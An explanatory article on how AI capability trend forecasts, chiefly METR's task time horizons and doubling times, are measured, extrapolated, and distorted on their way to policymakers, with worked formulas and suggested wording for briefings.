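# Communicating AI capability trend forecasts to policymakers

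## What a trend forecast says and how it reaches policymakers

Researchers who track progress in AI measure what each new model can do and plot the results against the models' release dates. The plotted results show a capability trend, and a trend forecast is a prediction made by extending that trend into the future. The best-known forecast comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers reported in March 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend held for another five years and carried over to real work, models would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

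The chart behind that claim soon reached people who do not read technical papers. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it helped stir up calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. Judging such a use of the chart requires knowing roughly how METR makes it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

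METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. To calculate it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first assembled a task suite, a fixed set of 170 tasks that a computer can score. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person about 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

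Those lengths come mostly from timing people as they do the tasks. The researchers recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and collected more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) When METR has no usable human time for a task, someone estimates one. Estimates are most common for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

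Then a model attempts the same tasks, about eight times each, with software around it that lets it run programs and use tools. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Models pass most of the short tasks and fail most of the long ones, with a good deal of scatter in between, and METR draws a smooth curve through the scatter:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR knows t for every task and which attempts passed, so a computer searches for the values of h and β that make those passes and failures most likely. When a task is exactly as long as h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) = 1/2, so p is 50%.

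Suppose a model has h = 60 minutes and β = 1, so the formula becomes p = 1/(1 + t/60). Its success rate is then 80% on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task, and 20% on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes, and its 50% time horizon is one hour. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A news report could correctly give either figure as a model's time horizon, provided it also gave the success rate.

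### From a row of points to a date in the future

Each model supplies one point on the chart. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. This range is too wide for an ordinary linear axis. If GPT-2's point were one millimetre high, GPT-4's, at about five minutes, would be about 16 centimetres high, and o3's would be 3.3 metres high.

METR's usual chart instead has a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. If each doubling takes up one centimetre, then 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes sit one centimetre apart, the increase from GPT-2 to o3 fits into 12 centimetres, and steady doubling appears as a straight line. But equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI model than going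 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the points and calculated the doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double, from its slope. The result was 207 days, or about 6.8 months. A rough hand calculation gives a similar result. Going from 2 seconds to 110 minutes is a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in about 74 months, which makes one doubling every 6.3 months. The fitted figure is a little longer because the line is fitted to all the leading models, and o3 lies above it.

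To extrapolate is to carry the line on past the last measurement. The arithmetic is

H(t) = H0 · 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the time horizon at the start, d is the doubling time and t is the time that has passed since the start, in the same unit as d. (This t is calendar time. In the earlier formula the same letter meant the length of a task.) A forecaster writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, did a sum of this kind. The leading model on METR's suite was then Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours, and the forecaster wanted a figure for the end of 2026, some 400 days after that model's release. With a doubling time of 207 days the formula gives 5 × 2^(400/207), or about 19 hours. METR's own figure for models since 2023, which it published that January, was 131 days, and with that the answer is about 42 hours. So the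 choice of which stretch of the past to extend more than doubles the forecast, before anyone has said a word about the future.

The forecaster's middle estimate was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, at about 12 hours. The formula would have predicted between 6 and 8. This is only one model, and it was near the upper limit of what the suite could measure, but it illustrates how far a single measurement can fall from a good trend line.

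Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's method estimates time horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth in time horizons is a pattern in the results and does not come from the curve-fitting. For the same reason, the method doesn't explain why the pattern should continue. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged this when they extended their trend to a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They got a central date of mid-2029 and a range about two years wide, but added that most of their uncertainty lay outside that range, in whether the trend would change and whether results on test tasks carry over to real work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, repeats the exercise for a working day, week, month and year, and includes a condition short enough for any slide, that its dates hold "if the fitted trend continues".

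### What the interval covers

GPT-5's time horizon on the enlarged suite is 214 minutes, and METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from data by a method that would cover the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If a coin lands heads 55 times in 100 tosses, the interval for its true chance of heads is about 45% to 65%. With 5,500 heads in 10,000 tosses, the interval narrows to between 54% and 56%. METR's interval is wide because a strong model's time horizon depends on the long tasks in the suite, and there are few of them.

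METR cannot repeat its experiment thousands of times, so it simulates the repeats on a computer. For each one, the computer randomly draws families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then the model's attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. The same item can be drawn more than once. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons. It shows how much the estimate would have changed if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind.

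The interval leaves out errors in the human times. METR estimates, in a note on its modelling, that four in five individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, traced the effect of these errors through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

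Kwa and colleagues had already given a reason to expect this. If the suite's tasks are easy, every model's time horizon comes out too high, and the trend line shifts up without changing slope. An official can therefore rely more on "doubling every so many months" than on "this model can do three-hour tasks", even though the second sounds more straightforward.

### Other figures that officials meet

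In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks, at 80% success, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score with no natural unit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic has progressed on this index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That figure is a ratio of two speeds, so it isn't comparable to a doubling time.

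### From the paper to the speech

Some officials get these numbers almost first-hand. METR lists AISI as a partner and gives technical help to the European AI Office. foxphilip's explainer for policy readers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. For most other officials, the numbers pass from the technical paper to a summary chart, then to social media posts, news stories, a briefing note and finally a speech. At each step, someone shortens the text for readers with less time.

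When a paper's results are turned into a chart, the pages on limitations are the first thing to be dropped. METR makes up for some of this on its live chart page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a long list of questions and answers and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was using. Other summaries are less precise. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* opens by wrongly describing the time horizon as the longest task a model can complete, and gives the correct method further down.

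Social media posts leave out more, because a screenshot shows the trend line without the accompanying questions and answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing such screenshots on X, often to suggest that models will soon replace much of the office workforce.

News stories tend to leave out what METR measured. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reports that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months. The seven-month figure is right, but "good" replaces the tasks, the hours they take humans and the 50% success rate.

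A British example can be traced further, as far as Parliament. In December 2025 AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public review of its test results. The executive summary states that performance "in some areas" is doubling every eight months, without naming the areas in that sentence. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, was more exact, stating that the duration of some cyber tasks was roughly doubling. Computer Weekly then wrote that the duration of cyber tasks AI systems can complete without human direction "appears to be doubling every eight months", which dropped "some" and "roughly" but kept a hedge.

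The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), written for people who would not read the report, promised a summary that would "cut through hype and misinformation". According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister answering questions in the House of Lords on 26 January 2026 told peers that AISI had reported a "sharp rise" in capabilities over the past 18 months and that continued growth was "almost certain". The minister gave no figure for either.

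That line may not come from the report. In a written answer in October 2025, two months before the report appeared, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan described a "clear upward trend" over the past 18 months "which we expect to continue" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Both statements refer to the same 18 months, so it looks as though a stock sentence was already in use and stayed in use after newer numbers were available, with "expect" later changed to "almost certain".

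Trade press coverage in May 2026 also distorted AISI's next estimate, a doubling time of 4.7 months. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* opened by saying that newer models had doubled the length of their tasks "in just 4.7 months". This presents a rate measured over more than a year as a single event, although the article later quoted AISI in full. AISI had described its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", but Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) called the result a "fundamental shift in the physics of technological risk".

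Two British chains and a few stories about METR are too few to show how often each kind of detail is lost. In these cases, the success rate and the type of task were dropped early, and the doubling time lasted longest, presumably because it makes a good headline.

### When a reader has read it correctly

A policymaker has understood a trend forecast if they can say what the researchers measured, how fast it grew, how uncertain the figures are and what would change the forecast, none of which requires knowing the formula.

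One sentence from AISI is a good example of the first part, because a reader who remembers most of it will know what AISI measured. It gives the AI model (Claude Sonnet 4.5), the success rate (80%), the length of task (16 minutes of an expert's time) and the limit AISI set on the model's computing budget. It also says that the estimate holds for cyber tasks similar to those in AISI's suite.

METR measured the time horizon of leading models, which is how long a task takes a person when the models succeed at it half the time. The tasks were mostly in software. As of January 2026, the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The 95% interval for the doubling time was 107 to 161 days, and the estimate for any one model could easily be off by a factor of two.

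News stories are least likely to include the last part, what would change the forecast. Kwa and colleagues expected that training models to act more independently, and later automating AI research itself, would probably speed up the trend, and that limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down. The forecast also depends on the test. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with largely the same models on the chart. By the following month, the new suite was close to saturation, the point at which tasks are too easy to tell the best models apart, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time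 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results where the work calls for judgment.

By this standard, Computer Weekly's sentence includes the growth rate and about half of what AISI measured, while Coast FM's includes only the growth rate. A peer who had only the minister's answer could have said that capabilities were rising but could not have answered any of the four questions.

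## Stating what the number measures

Most mistakes about METR's chart concern what its researchers measured. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, published with METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review also found that readers often misinterpret the chart and blamed the complexity of its measures.

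The same few misreadings recur in the press, on social media and in parliament, and most start from a correct number. A writer can usually prevent them by adding one sentence next to the number.

### The hours are human hours

A time horizon is given in hours, so it is easy to read as how long an AI model can work alone. When the leading time horizon more than doubled from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, akimakimov wrote in *AGI Progress Journal* that this suggested Anthropic had made a breakthrough in "sustained agent autonomy".

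The hours on METR's chart measure how long a task takes a human expert, not how long an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task) can run. Agents are typically several times faster than the expert when they succeed. METR says this is partly because they can often write in one go a program that a person would write, run and fix several times. If a model with a 12-hour time horizon works six times as fast as a person, it finishes a 12-hour task in two hours. The same model could also run for three days and fail at a task that takes a person 20 minutes.

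Kwa describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" means that the work has to happen in order. If a model solves 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row, METR counts that as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could have split the problems between them. So a company's announcement that its agent ran unattended for 30 hours is not enough to place the agent on METR's chart.

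The hours also depend on who does the task. METR's contractors were skilled but new to each project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project, or a top engineer at an AI company, would have needed less time. Writers can cover both points in one sentence: "The hours are how long the task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, not how long the AI works."

### What a 50% success rate allows

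Ajeya Cotra's March 2026 post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* said Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed "around half the time" at software tasks that take a human engineer about five hours. AI Productivity's article on the post, *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*, defined the time horizon as the length of task a model can "reliably complete without human intervention". The article gave the 50% rate soon afterwards, but a reader who remembered only the definition would have expected the model to complete five-hour tasks reliably.

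Kwa rejects this reading directly. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because a failure would be costly and hard to spot. How far the time horizon shrinks at a higher success rate follows from METR's curve, which can be rewritten in terms of odds:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

As before, p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% time horizon and β the steepness of the curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% time horizon is

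t = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

If a model has a 50% time horizon of h = 12 hours and, for illustration, β = 0.6, then (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.1 and its 80% time horizon is about 1.2 hours. With the same 50% time horizon and a steeper curve, β = 1, the 80% time horizon is three hours.

| Success rate | Task length if β = 0.6 | Task length if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 3 hours |
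| 90% | 19 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 98% | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |

Real models show the same kind of drop. On METR's original task suite, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8.

The figures in the bottom rows of the table are calculated, and nobody should publish figures like them as measurements. Kwa estimates that to measure a 99% time horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98% of them, and its measured 99% time horizon would be zero.

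The 80% figure is better supported, but it isn't a separate measurement either. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so improvement on very long tasks can flatten a model's curve and shorten its 80% time horizon, even if the model hasn't got worse at anything. Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates, very roughly, that correcting for them would lower the best models' 50% time horizons by 30% and raise their 80% time horizons by 20%. In the example, the 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 8.4, and the 80% horizon would rise from 1.2 hours to 1.4.

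Success "half the time" is an average over tasks of a given length, and the model's success rate varies from task to task. According to METR, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is more useful to a manager than an even chance on every task would be, provided the manager can learn to tell in advance which tasks the model can do reliably.

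"80%" is also ambiguous, as *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains. METR's figure is roughly the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty. For a task picked at random, the post estimates that the length is about ten times shorter, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. An official deciding whether to give a model a pile of unread casework would need the shorter figure.

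Claude Opus 4.6 is a real case close to the example, with a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports in the same post that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

A model with a 50% success rate can still be useful. Suppose the model succeeds with probability p at a task that takes a person T hours. If checking its attempt takes c hours and the person redoes the whole task after a failure, the expected human time is c + (1 − p)T, so using the model saves time whenever c is less than pT. For a 12-hour task at 50%, two hours of checking bring the expected time down to eight hours, while six hours of checking save nothing. The formula assumes that checking catches every failure, so it leaves out the harm from any mistakes that get through.

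In May 2026, when METR's figure for the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had set off alarm on social media, Gary Marcus made the success rate a main objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, called 50% a low bar and wrote that a chart based on it does not address reliability at all. He is right that 50% is a low bar. But METR found very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher rates. If so, requiring a higher success rate lowers the trend line but does not make it less steep. If the 80% figure is a tenth of the 50% figure, it is 3.3 doublings behind, or about 14 months at METR's January 2026 rate of 131 days per doubling. If the gap is fourfold, the lag is about nine months.

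The briefing note could include the sentence "On tasks of this length, the model fails about half the time, so a person still has to check the result."

### Software and other work

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 22 November 2026) covered METR's latest update, but its headline left out both the success rate and the type of work. The second half of the headline added that AI "Still Fails the Judgment Test", a caveat most headlines lack, but a reader would still take "human work" to include nursing, negotiating and filing a tax return.

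METR tested mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. When its researchers applied the method elsewhere, time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive images poorly. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour time horizon in software would have one of 7 to 18 minutes in visual computer use. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Marcus gave the example of a two-hour film that nobody has seen before. A 16-hour time horizon in software is no evidence that a model could watch the film and sensibly discuss its plot.

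The growth rate carries over to other fields better than the level does. METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined, but with different starting points. An official could therefore reasonably expect quick improvement in another field without knowing how good the models are there today.

Even within software, length is an imperfect guide to difficulty. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices, and found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly track an engineer's hours, and Kwa doesn't know why the link between length and difficulty fails there. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's description of agents as strongest on software tasks that are easy to verify and need little new thinking. The post then compares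 GPT-5.4's grades of METR's tasks on various properties with how hard each task was for AI models. It presents the results as modest further evidence that simple, measurable properties don't capture where the models are strong. So there is no short checklist to give an official, and the safest course is to name the kind of task METR tested.

Those tasks also differ from ordinary work in the same field. Transformer's first criticism of the chart is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR concedes much of this. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. In the original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their results dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

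Kwa adds two reasons why a test like this could make models look more capable than they are. Its designers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, which could favour the kinds of task where progress is quickest. AI companies can also train their models on any task that a computer can score, so the models get a lot of practice at such tasks.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real work from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index.

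Cotra points out that agents have also done better than a naive reading of their time horizons would have suggested. They have written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run), each of which would take a person weeks or months, although they did so imperfectly. These tasks were very precisely specified, so how well someone has defined a task may matter as much as how long it would take a person.

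A suitable warning is: "These are self-contained software tasks that a computer can score. Results for other work can be far lower."

### The November 2026 update

In the full title of METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Faisal reports from the technology news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The doubling time on the original chart was seven months. Faisal and Newsroom America both give it as about four, a figure that dates from January 2026.

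Marcus warned in May that few exponential processes continue unimpaired, giving the example of a baby who doubles in weight in four months but does not keep doubling until college. The November results show no slowdown so far, but they can't show whether one will come.

The models did much worse on tasks METR added that call for judgment. In one, they had to design new tests of AI systems, and the METR staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

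One explanation is how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show, as in choosing a new line of research.

Officials will want to quote the result about test design. They should take the wording from METR's own post, because Newsroom America was summarising a magazine article about that post. Faisal's headline needs only a small change to match the measurement. If the working week is METR's usual 50% figure, the headline could read, "AI models can now do about half of the week-long software tasks in a test, but still do poorly where the work calls for judgment."

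### Twice as long is not twice as good

On METR's curve, doubling a model's time horizon (h) multiplies its odds of success on a task by 2^β, which is about 1.5 when β is 0.6. If the horizon grows from 12 to 24 hours, the model's success rate rises from 50% to 60% on a 12-hour task and from 82% to 87% on a one-hour task. The gain is at most about 10 percentage points at any task length, or 17 if β is 1. Coast FM's phrase for the trend, that AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months, could easily be read as predicting a much larger change, that AI will do twice as much of people's work.

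Doublings also differ in how much improvement they require. On the curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so a model could go through almost four doublings in that range with little real improvement, and then need a great deal of improvement for the next one.

A more capable agent needs help less often, but Kwa expects its failures to be more complex and to take a person longer to sort out. Suppose an engineer used to step in ten times a day for six minutes each time, and now does so five times for 12 minutes each. The engineer still spends an hour a day on the agent's mistakes. To measure how much the agent speeds up the work, a researcher would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the task themselves. Kwa suggests using screen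 recordings or logs from programming tools for this.

A report of the doubling time needs a sentence such as "Each doubling means the tasks are twice as long, not that AI can do twice as much of anyone's job."

### From tasks to jobs

The step from tasks to jobs matters most to legislators. On 25 February 2026, a peer in the House of Lords asked the government whether it had tested a case in which AI destroys jobs faster than it creates them. According to the official record, as reproduced by Westminster Brief, the peer mentioned an estimated net loss of about 8% of jobs, said that AI capability was "doubling roughly every eight months" in some domains, and asked whether it might be prudent to stress-test the government's assumptions.

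The peer used the number more carefully than most. The figure matches the one AISI had published two months earlier, and the peer kept both "some" and "roughly", which others had dropped. The conclusion was also modest. People run stress tests to see what would happen if things went badly, and fast progress in some fields is a fair reason to run one.

But AISI's eight-month doubling time is for the length of cybersecurity tasks and doesn't measure how fast jobs disappear. Putting it next to an estimate of job losses suggests that the losses might double on the same schedule. The minister did not ask which domains the peer meant. In reply, the minister mentioned "rapidly advancing capabilities" and a plan to train 10 million workers, but did not say whether the government would run the test. The peer could have made the same case without the ambiguity: "AI models can now handle cybersecurity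 tasks about twice as long as they could eight months ago. Nobody knows what that means for jobs, so will the Government test a bad case?"

METR gives several reasons why even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate every job with an eight-hour day. People who know their workplace get more done in eight hours than the newcomers METR timed. Time horizons also vary greatly between fields. Most jobs don't consist of separate, well-specified tasks, since they involve other people and results that no computer can score.

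Time horizons become harder to interpret as they get longer. Kwa asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual guidance from a manager, or that it can do the person's job with no guidance. METR's suite couldn't distinguish between the two because none of its tasks involved interacting with a person.

AI companies make the same distinction when they describe their own staff's work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though the name suggests a whole job. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. Google's October safety report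 for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) likewise finds that parts of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved.

A briefing can distinguish test results from effects on jobs by saying, "The chart shows which tasks AI can do in a test, but not how many jobs those tasks make up or what else the jobs involve."

### Shorter time horizons inside the companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) goes further than these cautions, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the famous charts on both the level of AI capability and its growth. At 80% success, the time horizons expected for the companies' models are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google finds. For the best models on 1 September 2026, Naam puts the expected 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about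 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes.

The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post with the same main title as the one from September. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking on the training of new models but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a model after training.

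OpenAI's figures of "nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks" and "12 minutes" can both be right under METR's formula. A curve that passes through 46% at about 2.8 hours and 80% at 12 minutes has a β of about 0.6 and a 50% time horizon of about two hours. A critic and an admirer could therefore each quote OpenAI correctly but give figures that differ by a factor of ten.

Naam responds to several objections, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the best measure. Naam's expected time horizons are converted from scores on that index, so the ratios compare the companies' data with estimates, not with METR's test results. The conversion may overestimate the time horizons. METR's November figure was about a working week at 50% success. If that means 40 hours, and the old four-to-sixfold gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons still holds, the 80% time horizon would be seven to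 ten hours, not 26.7. That would still be 30 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

A second objection is that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible, because people at work ask for things that depend on a missing file or a mistaken idea. METR excludes such tasks as far as it can. Even a small share of them makes a large difference at 80%. If a tenth of all requests are impossible, a model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which means odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. In the earlier example, with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 80% time horizon would fall from 1.2 hours to about 22 minutes, while the 50% time horizon would fall only from 12 hours to 8.3.

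The third is that Anthropic, whose data Naam mostly had to leave out, may be far ahead of the other two companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, which gives this some support, but Google's report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Outsiders can't check how much of the difference is real, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants every company to publish what OpenAI has.

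A simpler reply is that METR already expected time horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and a 33-fold gap is smaller than the one it measured for visual computer use. The two figures may also count human hours differently. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to its own researchers, who know the code, the same task will count as shorter than it would with METR's participants, who are new to it. On this view, Naam has found a second quantity, the time horizon at work, and METR's time horizon can still be correct as a measure of test results.

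Naam's claim about growth, if correct, would do more damage to the forecasts. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated charts predict. A constant gap between test and workplace would only delay the forecast dates, but a widening one would mean that METR's doubling time doesn't apply to real work. Four months of data from one company are not enough to show whether the gap is widening. Until there are more data, a briefing that uses METR's trend to make a point about the workplace should include the company figures.

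### A headline and a caption

With the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a headline sentence that avoids these errors could read:

> In tests by the nonprofit METR, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours.

The caption under the chart can hold what the headline has no room for:

> Each point is one AI model, placed by its release date. Its height shows the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person new to the project needs; the AI is usually faster. The tasks are self-contained, mostly in software, and scored by a computer. The lengths are several times shorter for 80% success, and can be far shorter still for other kinds of work. The chart does not show how much of any job AI can do.

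An editor who needs a shorter version can first cut the names of the model and METR. "In tests, AI succeeds at half of 12-hour software tasks" has ten words and still includes the success rate, task length and type of work.

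## Stating how fast the trend is growing

A forecaster can describe the same growth as a percentage rate, a doubling time, a yearly multiple, or the date when the trend reaches some threshold. Readers could convert one into another with a calculator, but most will guess instead, and their guesses depend heavily on which version they see.

Suppose the leading model has a 50% time horizon of 10 hours today. The table projects this horizon forward using METR's original doubling time of seven months and the later figures of about four and 3.6 months. The threshold in the last column is 167 hours, or one working month.

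| Doubling time | Growth per month | Yearly multiple | Time horizon after two years | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10% | 3.3 | 108 hours | 28 months |
| 4 months | 19% | 8 | 640 hours | 16 months |
| 3.6 months | 21% | 10 | 1,020 hours | 15 months |

If d is the doubling time in months, the conversions are:

monthly growth = 2^(1/d) − 1

yearly multiple = 2^(12/d)

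months to grow from H0 to H = d · log2(H/H0)

Going from 10 hours to 167 is a factor of 16.7, or about 4.06 doublings, which takes a little over 16 months at four months per doubling.

After two years, a forecast with a four-month doubling time is about six times as large as one with a seven-month doubling time, because two years hold 6 doublings rather than 3.4. The two doubling times sound similar, probably because people subtract one from the other and three months isn't long. The ratio between the forecasts doubles every 9.3 months (7 × 4 divided by 7 − 4), so after four years it is about 35. Shortening the doubling time from 4 months to 3.6 matters much less, because the ratio between those forecasts takes three years to double.

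Percentages can also mislead. A quantity that multiplies by 8 each year grows by 700%, which a listener can easily take for sevenfold growth. The rule of 72, a common shortcut that estimates doubling time as 72 divided by the percentage growth rate, fails when growth is this fast. It works well at 9% a day (eight days) and tolerably at 26% a day (2.8 days, when the true figure is 3.0), but at 700% a year it gives just over a month, when the true figure is four months.

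### Exponential growth bias

People tend to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it is repeatedly multiplied, an error known as exponential growth bias. The epidemiologist Kucharski notes in *Exponentially counterintuitive* that a drop of water doubling in size every minute would fill Wembley Stadium in 46 minutes. The stadium would be only half full after 45 minutes.

The Dutch researcher Willem Wagenaar and colleagues studied the bias in the 1970s, mostly by giving students a short series of numbers to continue. In one example an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975, growing about 2.7-fold each year. If it goes on like that, it reaches 22,026 in 1980. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe typical answers with a simple formula. When the true yearly factor is e^b, people extrapolate as if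 it were

α · e^(βb)

where β is the share of the growth they take into account and α is a general readiness to name big numbers. For numbers in a list, β was about 0.2 for most people. With α = 1, that turns the yearly factor of 2.7 into 1.2, and the answer for 1980 into about 400.

The 0.2 figure comes from a 1975 experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls this much-cited study seriously flawed, so readers shouldn't rely much on the exact value. Other researchers have found the bias with different methods.

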